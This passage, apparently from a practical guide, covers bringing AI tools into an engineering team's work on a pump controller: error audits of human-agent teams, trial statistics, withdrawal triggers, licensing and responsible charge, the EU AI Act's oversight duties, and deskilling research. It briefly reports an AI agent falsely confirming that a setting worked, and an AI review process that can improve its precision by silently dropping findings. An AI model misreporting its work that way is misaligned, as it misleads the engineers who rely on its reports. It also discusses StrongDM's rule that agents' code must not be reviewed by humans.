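Planting errors measures recall, but it can't show how people and AI agents share the work of correcting errors over a job lasting hours. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) provide unusually detailed data on this in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*. One scientist and a team of AI agents used a beamline, an instrument that sends a narrow X-ray beam from a particle accelerator through a sample. A lead agent passed on the scientist's instructions to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose the next measurement and reported the results.

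The work took three sessions with more than 50 active hours. The researchers kept every message, and an AI system searched the messages for corrections, or points where somebody showed that an earlier claim or action was wrong. It found 392. The table gives totals across the three sessions.

| | Made the error | Noticed it | Reported the fix in a later message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 | 1 |
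| Lead agent | 190 | 176 | 74 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 | 70 |
| Nobody identified | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining 247 corrections have no entry in the last column. Of these, 146 corrected only a belief, such as a wrong diagnosis; 89 included the fix in the same message; and 12 had no fix reported in any message.

The agents noticed most of the errors, and the lead agent noticed 88 of its own 190 errors. The scientist noticed 15% of all errors while writing under 1% of the text, and left nearly every repair to the agents. The scientist made 21 errors, mostly slips such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value ten times too large or small, and the agents caught 19 of them.

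The agents mostly found problems by reading code and logs, while the scientist often found them by looking at the plots and asking whether the results made physical sense. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. But the points on the plot lay on a 0.05 mm grid because the setting had no effect. A specialist agent then corrected the code. In another case, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and the agents found a bias in how they chose the next position.

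The pump team could have the same problem. The tool may correctly report that the cold-start limit in the settings is eight seconds, while another part of the program makes the motor run for twelve. An engineer who checks the motor's current on a test pump would see the longer run at once. If reviewers have only a few minutes for each change, that time may be better spent observing the pump's behaviour than reading code the tool has already checked.

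Nobody planted errors, so the audit could count only those that somebody noticed, and the 15% does not measure the scientist's recall. All the agents ran mainly on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so an error that this model tends to overlook might have passed all of them, leaving only the scientist to catch it. The results also come from one scientist and one instrument. The audit itself is fairly reliable. Two OpenAI models confirmed about 80% of the corrections in full, including who did what, and a human annotator confirmed 18 of a sample of 21.

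### Running a trial beside the old process

A new tool should first be tried on live cases without influencing them. Engineers do the task as before without seeing the tool's answers, and the team compares the two sets of answers afterwards. Past cases are good for choosing a tool, but a live trial also tests it on current products, incomplete fault reports and failed connections to the records. The tool's mistakes do no harm during the trial because the old process continues.

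The team has to decide how many cases are enough. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 independent cases without an error is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 error-free cases support the claim that the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The general shortcut is called the rule of three:

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 / number of error-free cases

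If errors do occur, the limit rises, and the team needs more cases to reach the same 1%.

| Errors in 300 cases | Upper limit on the error rate | Cases needed to reach 1% with that many errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |

The rule is easy to misuse. Suppose the pump team runs the tool beside its engineers for six weeks, and the tool misses no serious defects in 300 changes. Only about 15 of those changes had a serious defect, so the tool had about 15 chances to miss one. The upper limit on its miss rate is therefore 18%, not the 1% the team would get by counting all 300 changes. To show that the tool misses fewer than 1% of serious defects, the team would need 300 defective changes, which would take two and a half years to collect. A tool that misses 10% would probably miss one long before then. The team can shorten the wait by planting errors.

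Related cases are a problem here, as they were in Kwon's test. Kwon's reviewers produced 178 claims about the code in one arrangement, and a scoring program found none of them false. The rule of three would put the error rate below 1.7%, while Kwon gives 2.1%, the upper end of a two-sided interval. But Kwon declined to treat the figure as a limit, because many of the claims came from the same file and a model had done the scoring. Likewise, 300 correct decisions about one type of pump do not establish the error rate for other types.

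The limit should also fit the task. A limit of 1% would be needlessly strict for filing fault reports, since the tool breaks even with the engineers when it misfiles 9.2% of them. That limit better suits the reports that the tool closes as repeats, all of which an engineer checks. At 25 of these a month, reaching 300 without a mistake would take a year, and the team should keep checking every one until then.

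### Giving the tool more work, and testing it again

After a successful trial, the team extends the tool's role in steps. At first, an engineer sees the tool's answers and decides each case. If the engineer rarely has reason to overrule them, the tool can act by itself while an engineer checks a sample. Each step applies to one task and one type of pump, because a result for filing complaints about flow sensors doesn't show how well the tool handles hazards in a new motor. Some tasks, such as clearing a change that could wreck a pump, should never reach the last step.

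The team has to repeat part of this process whenever the model changes. A new version may be better on average but worse at the pump team's kind of work, and reviewers who have learned where the old version was weak will look in the wrong places. The team keeps a fixed set of past changes with known outcomes, including last year's 120 serious defects, and runs every new version on it before use. It needs to record the model version with every result, and it should ask the supplier not to change the model without notice.

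Both versions should be run on the same cases, and only the cases where their results differ help show which is better. If the new version misses six defects that the old one found, and finds none that the old one missed, the chance of a split this uneven between equally good versions is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If it misses six and finds three new ones, the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 51%, so the test gives no reason to think that either version is better. The team should still read the six missed cases, because a missed dry-running hazard matters more than three new warnings about the display.

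It should also look at the findings a new version leaves out. If the new version reports only 10 changes a month, 8 of them defective, its precision rises from 60% to 80%, and the reviewers will welcome the shorter list. But its recall falls from 90% to 80%, which nobody will notice without the test set. Kwon similarly points out that an AI review process can improve its precision by dropping findings, and that nobody will see the loss unless somebody keeps and checks the dropped ones.

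The fixed set becomes a less reliable measure over time, because engineers adjust the tool's instructions until it does well on these cases, and a supplier that receives them may train a later model on them. Adding each month's new defects and planted errors reduces the problem, as does keeping a few that nobody uses while adjusting the tool.

### Deciding in advance when to withdraw it

People who depend on a tool will find reasons to keep it when something goes wrong, so the team should write down beforehand which results will make them stop using it or use it less. The triggers below suit the pump team's numbers.

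| What the team watches | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reports the tool files alone | 8 or more misfiled among the last 60 checked | The tool only suggests an owner, and an engineer files the report |
| Planted errors in reviewed changes | Reviewers catch 12 or fewer of the last 20 | The team accepts fewer changes until reviews take 45 minutes again |
| Defects found at customers | One serious defect that both the tool and the reviewer missed | Engineers review that kind of change without the tool until they know why both missed it |
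| Version of the model | The supplier changes it without notice | The tool returns to the trial stage until it passes the retest |

A trigger based on a count can go off by chance, and it can also miss a real decline. If the tool still files 94% of reports correctly, it will make eight or more errors among 60 reports about 3% of the time. If its accuracy has dropped to 85%, the trigger will go off about 70% of the time. The trigger for planted errors has similar error rates: reviewers with 80% recall would catch 12 or fewer of 20 about 3% of the time, and reviewers whose recall had fallen to 55% would do so about 75% of the time. The team will check the latest results against the trigger every month, so the risk of a false alarm over a year is higher than 3%. The team can accept this because the response is a few weeks of extra work, not a permanent ban.

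A single defect that reaches a customer is reason enough to look for a blind spot shared by the tool and the reviewer, and no statistical test is needed. The investigation should identify what both relied on. If both used the same out-of-date data sheet, a new model would not help.

Withdrawing the tool works only if the old process can take over. The pump team can review every change without the tool at 200 changes a month but not at 400, so at 400 the written plan must also state which changes will wait.

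A withdrawn tool can return to only part of its role. OpenAI paused the use of one of its internal models in 2026 and later restored it only to a limited extent. The pump team can likewise treat the tool's return as a separate decision with its own conditions. After a misfiling trigger, for example, the tool might first file only reports about the display, where a mistake does the least harm, while every other report goes to an engineer. Once it has filed enough of these correctly, it gets the next type of report back. If a trigger fires again during this period, the tool returns to the trial stage.

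## Naming who answers for the result

The pump team's responsible engineer signs every change the tool worked on, whether the tool is on trial, in full use or back in a limited role. Licensing law for engineers and architects defines what such a signature means, and most of the ideas in that law are older than automated analysis tools.

### What a professional declares with a seal

In the United States, each state licenses its own engineers and architects, who mark finished drawings and reports with a seal, a stamp with their name and licence number. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), an article on architectural practice, describes the seal as a personal attestation of responsible control, backed by a licence that the state can revoke. Sealing a drawing does not mean that the architect claims to have drawn every line or made no mistakes. In a dispute, the test is whether she used the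 skill and diligence of a reasonably prudent architect in similar circumstances. The same test applies whether a person or a language model produced the drawing.

NCARB, the national council of architectural licensing boards, defines responsible control as ultimate authority over a project's design and technical decisions, together with the knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate and integrate them. A manager who can stop a release but cannot judge a calculation does not meet this definition, and neither does a consultant who understands the calculation but cannot stop the release.

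Rules for engineers usually call this responsible charge, and they differ on how early it has to begin. California's rule, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 16 § 404.1*, lets an engineer either make the engineering decisions or review and approve them. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors explains in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) that the state's rule requires authority to change or reject the work throughout its development, and the ability to answer questions about the decisions. Mississippi's rule for architects, quoted in the Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *Newsletter November 2024* (2024), explicitly excludes late review. Under that rule, an architect who corrects documents prepared by people she did not supervise is not in responsible control, because she neither controlled the work nor knew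 it in detail while they were doing it.

That rule refers to "individuals", so it does not settle whether an AI agent works under the supervision of the person who instructs it. An engineer who sets the agent's constraints and inspects its intermediate results can reasonably claim to supervise it. That claim is much weaker for an engineer who receives a finished design from an agent that a colleague started.

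The pump team probably needs no seal, since many American states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says people who oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers, but this is only the society's position.

The team can still apply the licensing test to itself, and its process does poorly because the responsible engineer gets involved only after the design, review and tests are finished. This might meet California's wording, but probably not North Carolina's. For changes that affect the motor's protection, she should also agree the acceptance criterion with the designer before the work starts. That way, she would have known about the seal's ten-second limit before anyone wrote twelve seconds into the code.

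### What professional bodies have said about AI

The most detailed opinion, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, concerns an environmental engineer who used AI to draft both a report on a groundwater contaminant and the plans for changes to a site. The engineer's mentor had retired and no longer checked the work, and the engineer had never used the drafting software before. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

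The board judged the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had checked the text, but had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission and left out technical citations. Using AI for the plans was acceptable in itself, but sealing them was unethical because the engineer had not kept responsible charge, which NSPE defines as active involvement from conception to completion. By that definition, sealing the plans would have been just as improper if they had contained no errors.

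The board was less consistent about disclosure. It first reasoned that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant telling the client, then concluded that the engineer had no duty to do so unless the contract required it. It recommended that engineers consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

Other bodies have issued shorter statements with a similar message. NCARB's directors adopted a position in 2024, after 150 licensing board members attended a workshop on the subject, according to Building Enclosure's *NCARB's Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*. NCARB has also published model provisions, which are draft rules for states to adopt. ICOR, a coalition of regulators' organisations for architecture, interior design, landscape architecture, engineering and surveying, approved a joint statement in January 2026. As CLARB's *Highlights from the January 2026 ICOR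 Leadership Meeting* (2026) summarises it, AI can support practice but cannot replace professional judgement, ethical responsibility or regulatory accountability.

NCEES (2025), the council of state boards for engineers and surveyors, adopted a statement asking licensees to check AI results independently and document methods, data sources and assumptions. In Canada, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) states that engineers in Newfoundland and Labrador do not transfer or reduce their accountability by choosing an AI tool.

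These bodies agree on who answers for the work but differ on how much checking is enough. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024), asks engineers to review outputs for completeness and accuracy, and considers the existing rules adequate. The North Carolina board goes further, requiring that the engineer be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. The pump's eight-second limit is easy to reproduce from the data sheet and a few tests. A weak pattern that a tool finds in ten years of logs is much harder to reproduce, and a literal reading of this requirement would rule out some of the uses for which machine learning is most helpful.

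A team also has to know which of these texts can cost somebody a licence.

| Text | What it is | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina's rule on responsible charge | State regulation | Engineers and surveyors licensed there |
| The North Carolina board's AI guidelines | The board's advice on meeting its rules | Nobody directly, but the rules behind it bind |
| Mississippi's Rule 4.5.2 | State regulation | Architects licensed there |
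| The Texas board's opinion | Advice based on existing rules | Nobody directly, but the rules behind it bind |
| NCARB's model provisions | Draft rules for states | Nobody until a state adopts them |
| The NCEES and ICOR statements | Shared positions | Nobody |
| The NSPE board's opinion | Advice on ethics | Nobody |

Among these regulations, only Mississippi's mentions AI by name. Since 8 June 2026, architects there may not delegate critical decision-making to automated systems or AI (Mississippi State Board of Architecture, *New Architect Rules Effective June 8, 2026*, 2026). The board does not specify which decisions are critical. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed on the NCEES statement in a letter to licensees, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), and noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law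 or rule. NSPE likewise warns in its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* that its opinions are not legal advice.

New Jersey is considering a model policy on generative AI for all licensed professions. Assembly Bill A4731 would give the state's Division of Consumer Affairs six months to write it. Each licensing board would then have nine months, or until its next regular meeting after that, to adopt the policy with changes for its own profession. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, reported in October 2026 that the bill had cleared two Assembly committees and was waiting in a third, and that neither chamber had passed it.

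The bill does not name who will draft the policy or set any penalty. It also defines generative AI partly by "limited or no human oversight", but does not make clear whether this refers to how the system produces its output or how the professional uses it. If it refers to the professional's use, an engineer who checks everything carefully might fall outside the policy.

### The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

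Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

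Article 14 does not require a person to approve each result, except that two people must confirm a match made by remote biometric identification. A company could comply by assigning someone to watch the system and giving them the ability to stop it, if that suits the risk.

According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026), an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. For uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and parts of public infrastructure, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

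Most engineering tools will probably fall outside the duty. A tool that reviews code or drafts tests is not part of the finished product, and the Act mainly covers AI that performs a safety function in a product or whose failure endangers people. If the pump's controller used machine learning to decide when to stop the motor, it would come much closer to meeting the definition, especially in a public water supply, which is a listed use. For pumps elsewhere, the answer depends on which product law applies and whether an outside body has to assess the pump.

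The pump team's tool for sorting fault reports also deserves a check, because the list includes systems that allocate work based on workers' behaviour or personal characteristics, or that evaluate their performance. A tool that chooses an engineer by the part of the controller she maintains is unlikely to count, but one that favours engineers who close reports quickly might.

### Whether a person must approve every change

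Software teams disagree about this much more openly than licensed professions do. Guidelines from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and Debian, a volunteer operating system project, require human review of every change. They cite security and the need for human responsibility, according to Newman and colleagues. StrongDM, whose AI agents build software with little human involvement, tells them that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

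The best case for StrongDM's rule starts with how few extra defects rushed reading catches. At 400 changes a month, the pump team's tool misses two of the 20 serious defects, and someone has to resolve its flags in any case. If reviewers also spread their 160 hours evenly over all the changes, they find an assumed 55% of those two, or 1.1 on average, provided their misses are independent of the tool's. If their misses are strongly correlated with the tool's, they find about 0.55.

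| Dependence between tool and reviewer | Extra serious defects found a month | Review hours for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.1 | 145 |
| High | 0.55 | 290 |

The same hours would be enough for many tests on a real pump. A ban on reading code also has an advantage over a reading requirement that people quietly ignore. If everybody knows that nobody reads the code, the team has to build tests and safeguards that do not depend on a reader. An approval without comment looks like a second check in the records even if the approver never opened the code.

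The argument for reading everything is that tests and tools find what somebody has written down or what resembles past defects, so the defects they miss are more likely to involve a situation nobody thought of, such as the empty inlet. A reader can also ask why a change exists at all. For the pump team, catching one more serious defect every month or two could prevent an injury, which may well be worth 290 hours. A company that can restore yesterday's software within minutes can accept more risk than one whose mistake has already destroyed a seal.

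The two sides differ mainly on whether reading code finds defects that other checks would miss, and on how much harm an undetected defect does before somebody corrects it. Teams can measure both, and the answers will differ between kinds of change, so either rule is hard to defend for all code. Newman and colleagues say the debate is largely among vendors, standards bodies, researchers and people on social media. Neither side has published a trial comparing the two rules on similar work.

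When nobody has read a change, someone can still answer for the process that released it. That person wrote the acceptance criteria, chose the tests, restricted what the agent could alter and decided that this kind of change could go out unread. After a failure, she can explain those choices. She cannot explain why the change extended the limit to warm starts, because no person made or examined that decision. She could read the code afterwards to find out what it does, but she would be investigating the decision like any outsider.

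Under North Carolina's rule, an engineer has to be able to answer questions about the decisions in the work, so she could not seal work she hadn't read. The pump team can adopt a similar limit. Changes to the wording on the display may go out unread if tests cover them and the team can undo them at once, and the responsible engineer signs once for the whole arrangement. Any change that can affect when the motor stops has to be read and approved individually. Software can sort the changes by the files they touch, but an engineer has to maintain the list it sorts by, because a display routine may share code with the motor's protection.

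### Blame for the person nearest the failure

A signature can also put responsibility on somebody who had little influence over the result. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

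One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators relied on the light, and much of the blame still fell on them.

The pump team's responsible engineer could end up in a similar position. If she spends ten minutes on each approval, 200 changes a month take 33 hours and 400 take 67, more than a third of her working time. If she has only 20 hours for 400 approvals, she gets three minutes for each, enough to read the reviewer's conclusion but not to check it. The reviewer is probably under pressure too. If a faulty limit then wrecks a pump, the engineer's name is on the approval, but the manager who doubled the number of changes and the supplier whose tool missed the defect appear nowhere in the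 record.

A good objection to Elish is that an engineer asked to approve a change can refuse, which the operators could not do once the valve had stuck. Licensing rules rely on that power. If a professional could excuse a bad approval by blaming the schedule, she would have less reason to resist the schedule, and the public would lose a protection.

The NSPE case supports each argument in part. The board noted that the engineer was working without the mentor's usual checks, but it assigned the whole failure to the engineer and did not discuss the employer or the maker of the drafting tool, which is the pattern Elish describes. However, the engineer was not simply a crumple zone, because they had chosen an unfamiliar tool and barely looked at the plans, even though they checked the report thoroughly.

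How far Elish's claim applies to an approval therefore depends on whether the approver could realistically have said no. The pump team can check its own records for evidence. If the responsible engineer approved 2,400 changes last year and never sent one back for more information or more time, then either every file was complete or she could not in practice hold up a release. The team can quickly ask her which it was.

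The manager who sets the workload can also sign for it, so that responsibility is shared more accurately. Once a month, the manager records how many changes the team accepted, how many hours it had for review and approval, and whether the responsible engineer objected. The engineer is still responsible for a careless approval, but the record shows that the manager decided how much time was available.

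### An approval record for the cold-start limit

An approval is easier to defend or question if the record contains more than a name and a date. The North Carolina board asks engineers to keep data inputs and outputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and validation procedures. The Legal 500 article recommends recording what the machine contributed, the test, the source, who verified it and the result. Neither list includes what nobody checked, which is often the first thing an investigator needs to know. The full record for the pump's new cold-start limit could look like this.

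| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | The motor may run dry for 8 seconds instead of 5, only at start-up and only if the liquid was below 5 °C when the motor started |
| Tool and version | AI agent wrote the code; review tool produced the first analysis; both use model version 4.2 |
| Inputs | The plant's log for the week of the complaint, used with its permission; two older fault reports; the dry-running requirement; seal data sheet, issue C; the designer's note of her call about the thicker liquid |
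| What we checked, and how | Safe dry run of 10 seconds: the reviewer read the data sheet. Limits: eight written tests and 510 generated cases on the simulated pump. Cooling time of 5 seconds between interruptions: the seal's manufacturer, by phone. Other hazards: the reviewer's own list, saved before he saw the tool's findings |
| What we did not check, and why | A real pump at 0 °C with an empty inlet: we have no cold chamber. Worn seals: the data sheet covers new ones. Starts below −10 °C: no customer has reported any |
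| Who decided | Designer Brandt, reviewer Osei (45 minutes), responsible engineer Keller (10 minutes; agreed the criterion before the work began) |
| What would reopen the decision | A new seal or a new issue of the data sheet; another change of liquid at the plant; a motor that runs dry for more than 8.2 seconds; a customer who starts pumps below −10 °C |

The record shows that the same model wrote the code and analysed it, which the signatures alone would not show. The analysis may therefore miss mistakes the model made in the code. The data sheet, the saved list and the manufacturer's answer matter most here because none of them came from the model. The manufacturer's answer was given by phone, so it is the weakest of the three until the manufacturer confirms the figure in writing.

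The last field concerns this design decision, not the tool as withdrawal triggers do. The field has no effect unless somebody watches for each condition. The plant's service engineer could ask about the liquid at every visit, and the controller could report any dry run longer than 8.2 seconds.

A careful approver will hesitate most over the row listing what the team did not check, because it could help the other side in a lawsuit. That risk is real if the team did not check for an obvious danger. But every design leaves something untested, and a written reason shows that somebody considered the gap and accepted it. The responsible engineer should read this row first and, if she cannot accept a reason, withhold her approval until somebody closes the gap.

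The tool can fill in its own version, the inputs and the test results from its logs. People have to write the rest, particularly the gaps in the analysis, because a tool cannot be relied on to list the situations it failed to consider. At five minutes a change, records for all 200 changes would take about 17 hours a month, more than the team has to spare. Records for the 60 riskiest would take five hours. The other 140 can each have one line on who checked what.

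### What insurers and contracts make of the record

Professional liability insurers, who cover firms against claims over faulty work, have begun to examine how design firms use AI. The Legal 500 article reports that a firm may have to explain how it checks machine-assisted work and support its explanation with evidence. Good records can help, but the policy's terms determine coverage, so a firm should also ask its broker whether any exclusion affects work done with AI. Many firms may not have done this yet. Gonzales, McDonald and McMullin (2026), who write on construction law, remark that AI already does substantive project work, often without anyone asking what this means for liability.

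In a dispute, lawyers ask what method the firm used, who applied it and what proves that the review took place. If the firm kept no records, its staff have to reconstruct their decisions from memory, even if they reviewed the work carefully, and the missing records become another subject of inquiry. Complete records let a firm answer these questions, but its work still has to meet the standard of care.

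Once a contract includes a firm's written method, the customer can also hold the firm to it. If the pump company promises that a second engineer will review every change, but its own records show that nobody opened a third of them, the customer can prove that it broke the promise. The company should therefore promise only what its engineers have time to do, for example a named reviewer and a full record for every change to the motor's protection.

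The contract should also state whether customers' logs may go to an outside AI supplier, since the engineer in the NSPE case was wrong to share the client's data without asking. It should say whether the company must tell customers when it has used AI to help with a change, because under the NSPE board's conclusion, disclosure is optional unless the contract requires it.

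## Keeping engineers able to do and check the work

The responsible engineer's signature on the cold-start limit is a useful check only if she could have judged the limit herself. She learned to do so by analysing faults and changes, which the tool now does first. Researchers were studying what happens to such skills, mostly in control rooms, long before language models existed.

### Bainbridge's argument

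*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants where computers run the process and an operator stands by. Designers automate what they know how to and leave the operator the rest, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for years may have lost this skill. When operators have to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual.

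Diagnosing a fault depends on knowledge, which people recall quickly only if they use it often. They build this knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, so lessons without practice don't replace experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that operators who had moved from manual control to monitoring were relying on their old skills, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

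Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because even motivated people cannot keep their attention on something that hardly changes for more than about half an hour. Operators must also judge whether the computer is right, although it was installed because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

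The paper argues from examples and does not measure how fast skills fade. Much of it concerns operators who have seconds or minutes to act, and Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. A pump engineer can spend an afternoon on a problem and phone the plant with questions. But the paper's points about knowledge and the next generation also apply to her, because they don't depend on speed.

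### What the argument predicts for the pump team

If the engineers review all 200 changes a month without the tool, they have 120 serious defects a year to find, or 15 each. If every review starts from the tool's list, 108 of the 120 are already on it, which leaves 12 to find, or 1.5 per engineer a year. Those 12 are probably the harder ones.

If Bainbridge is right, the engineers' own recall will then fall, newcomers will never reach the usual 80%, and neither problem will be visible in the monthly figures. If recall falls to 60%, and the tool and the engineers miss defects independently, together they will still find 96% of defects, compared with 98% before. But the number they both miss will double, from 2.4 to 4.8 a year. If the team then had to withdraw the tool, the engineers would find 6 defects a month instead of 8.

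### Learning something new with AI help

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial at Anthropic to test how AI affects learning, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

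Developers who used AI scored 50% on average and those who didn't scored 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. If scores follow a bell curve, the average developer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some of its members spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into errors and had to resolve them.

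Developers' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. The groups were also small, with about 26 people spread across six patterns of use.

Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the result runs against its commercial interest. The trial still provides little evidence about experienced engineers over several years. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, but the quiz covered only material they had just encountered, so it measured whether they gained a new skill, not whether they lost an old one. They also took the quiz straight after the task, and the gap might have closed within a week or widened over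 a year.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested a tool closer to the pump team's AI agent. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code, and others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their program and had 20 minutes to extend it without the agent.

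Students who used the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately than the other students, but understood their programs much less. They were only slightly better at extending those programs, and were worse after the researchers adjusted for how well the first version worked. With the agent, students with weak programming knowledge produced first versions as accurate as those of stronger students. A manager who looks only at finished work may therefore be unable to tell which engineers understand it.

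Other findings on learning point in both directions.

| Source | People | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) | Adults solving logic puzzles | Those who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone | People who were struggling may have asked more often |
| *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) | 10,419 users of a site for programming contests, 2018 to 2025 | Signs of AI use went with slower progress for most users, but not for those linked to elite contests | The researchers inferred AI use from how people practised |
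| *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) | 69 learners aged 10 to 17, in an earlier experiment it cites | Access to a code generator did not damage learning | Children learning to program, not engineers |

The contest study covers the longest period, and it includes evidence that AI can help. Among newer users who reached one of the elite contests, those whose practice had shifted furthest towards the AI-like pattern tended to perform better without AI. The study's explanation is that some people use AI to add to their practice and others use it to replace practice. The contests admit people based on their own skill, so they tend to select the first group, whereas a company that hires engineers for what they produce with an AI tool does not.

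Long-term evidence on how AI affects skills is scarce because of limits in the available data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the largest records of AI use don't measure learning, and that the experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

### Experienced doctors before and after AI

Evidence on people who already have a skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors are usually judged by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

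*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. From late 2021, the centres used AI software on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

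The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

The doctors may have become less able or less attentive, but the centres also did almost twice as many examinations as before. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so they took more patients from their waiting lists. The study has no record of how long each examination took, so it can't show whether doctors were hurrying. On days with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain the lower rates on days with and without AI, but so could a loss of skill that the software only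 partly made up for.

Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much by themselves within a few months, which makes a rapid loss of ability harder to believe too. Reduced attention seems more likely, and the researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. Attention might return sooner than lost knowledge, but nobody followed these doctors long enough to find out.

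A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It analysed 4,712 matched examinations at one centre from 2021 to 2023, half of them with AI. The study included 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others did not change.

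This study covered more doctors over a longer time, but it had no comparison centre without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have improved even more without the software. In both studies, doctors still did about half of the examinations without AI after it was introduced. Neither study shows what happens to people who use a tool for every case, as the pump team would if its tool always went first.

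### How novice students judge AI output

Future engineers may do more checking than producing, so it matters what beginners notice. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals kept by 145 first-year software engineering students in Sydney over ten weeks. For each exchange with an AI, students recorded whether the answer was right, how they had checked it, how confident they were and, if they found a flaw, what they did about it.

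Students rated 790 of the 962 answers perfect, 167 slightly flawed and five badly wrong. The 172 flawed answers led to the following responses. An answer could have more than one kind of problem, and the percentages for actions exclude 23 descriptions that were too vague to classify.

| | Share |
|---|---|
| The answer did not suit the task, for example because it was too general or ignored the project's limits | 74.4% |
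| The answer contained an error | 16.9% |
| The student changed the answer directly | 51.0% |
| The student changed the instructions to the AI | 28.2% |
| The student asked for an explanation | 13.4% |
| The student rejected the answer | 7.4% |

The pattern is partly encouraging, because the pump engineer was also judging whether an answer suited the task when she phoned the plant. However, students used outside evidence, such as a reference document, in only eight of the 172 cases. They were also 0.43 points less confident in their judgement, on a five-point scale, when they saw a slight flaw than when they saw none.

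Nobody independently checked whether the answers were right, so the 790 perfect ratings may reflect either good answers or errors the students missed. The course also focused more on requirements and design than on code, which could explain why so few of the problems were errors. Shakiba and Chaffey did not measure whether students became better judges during the semester.

### Three skills that may fade at different rates

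These studies measured different things, and the pump team needs all of them. An engineer can be good at one and poor at another.

| Skill | Example for the pump team | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Listing the hazards of a new limit without help | Doctors' detection without AI fell in one study and held up in another |
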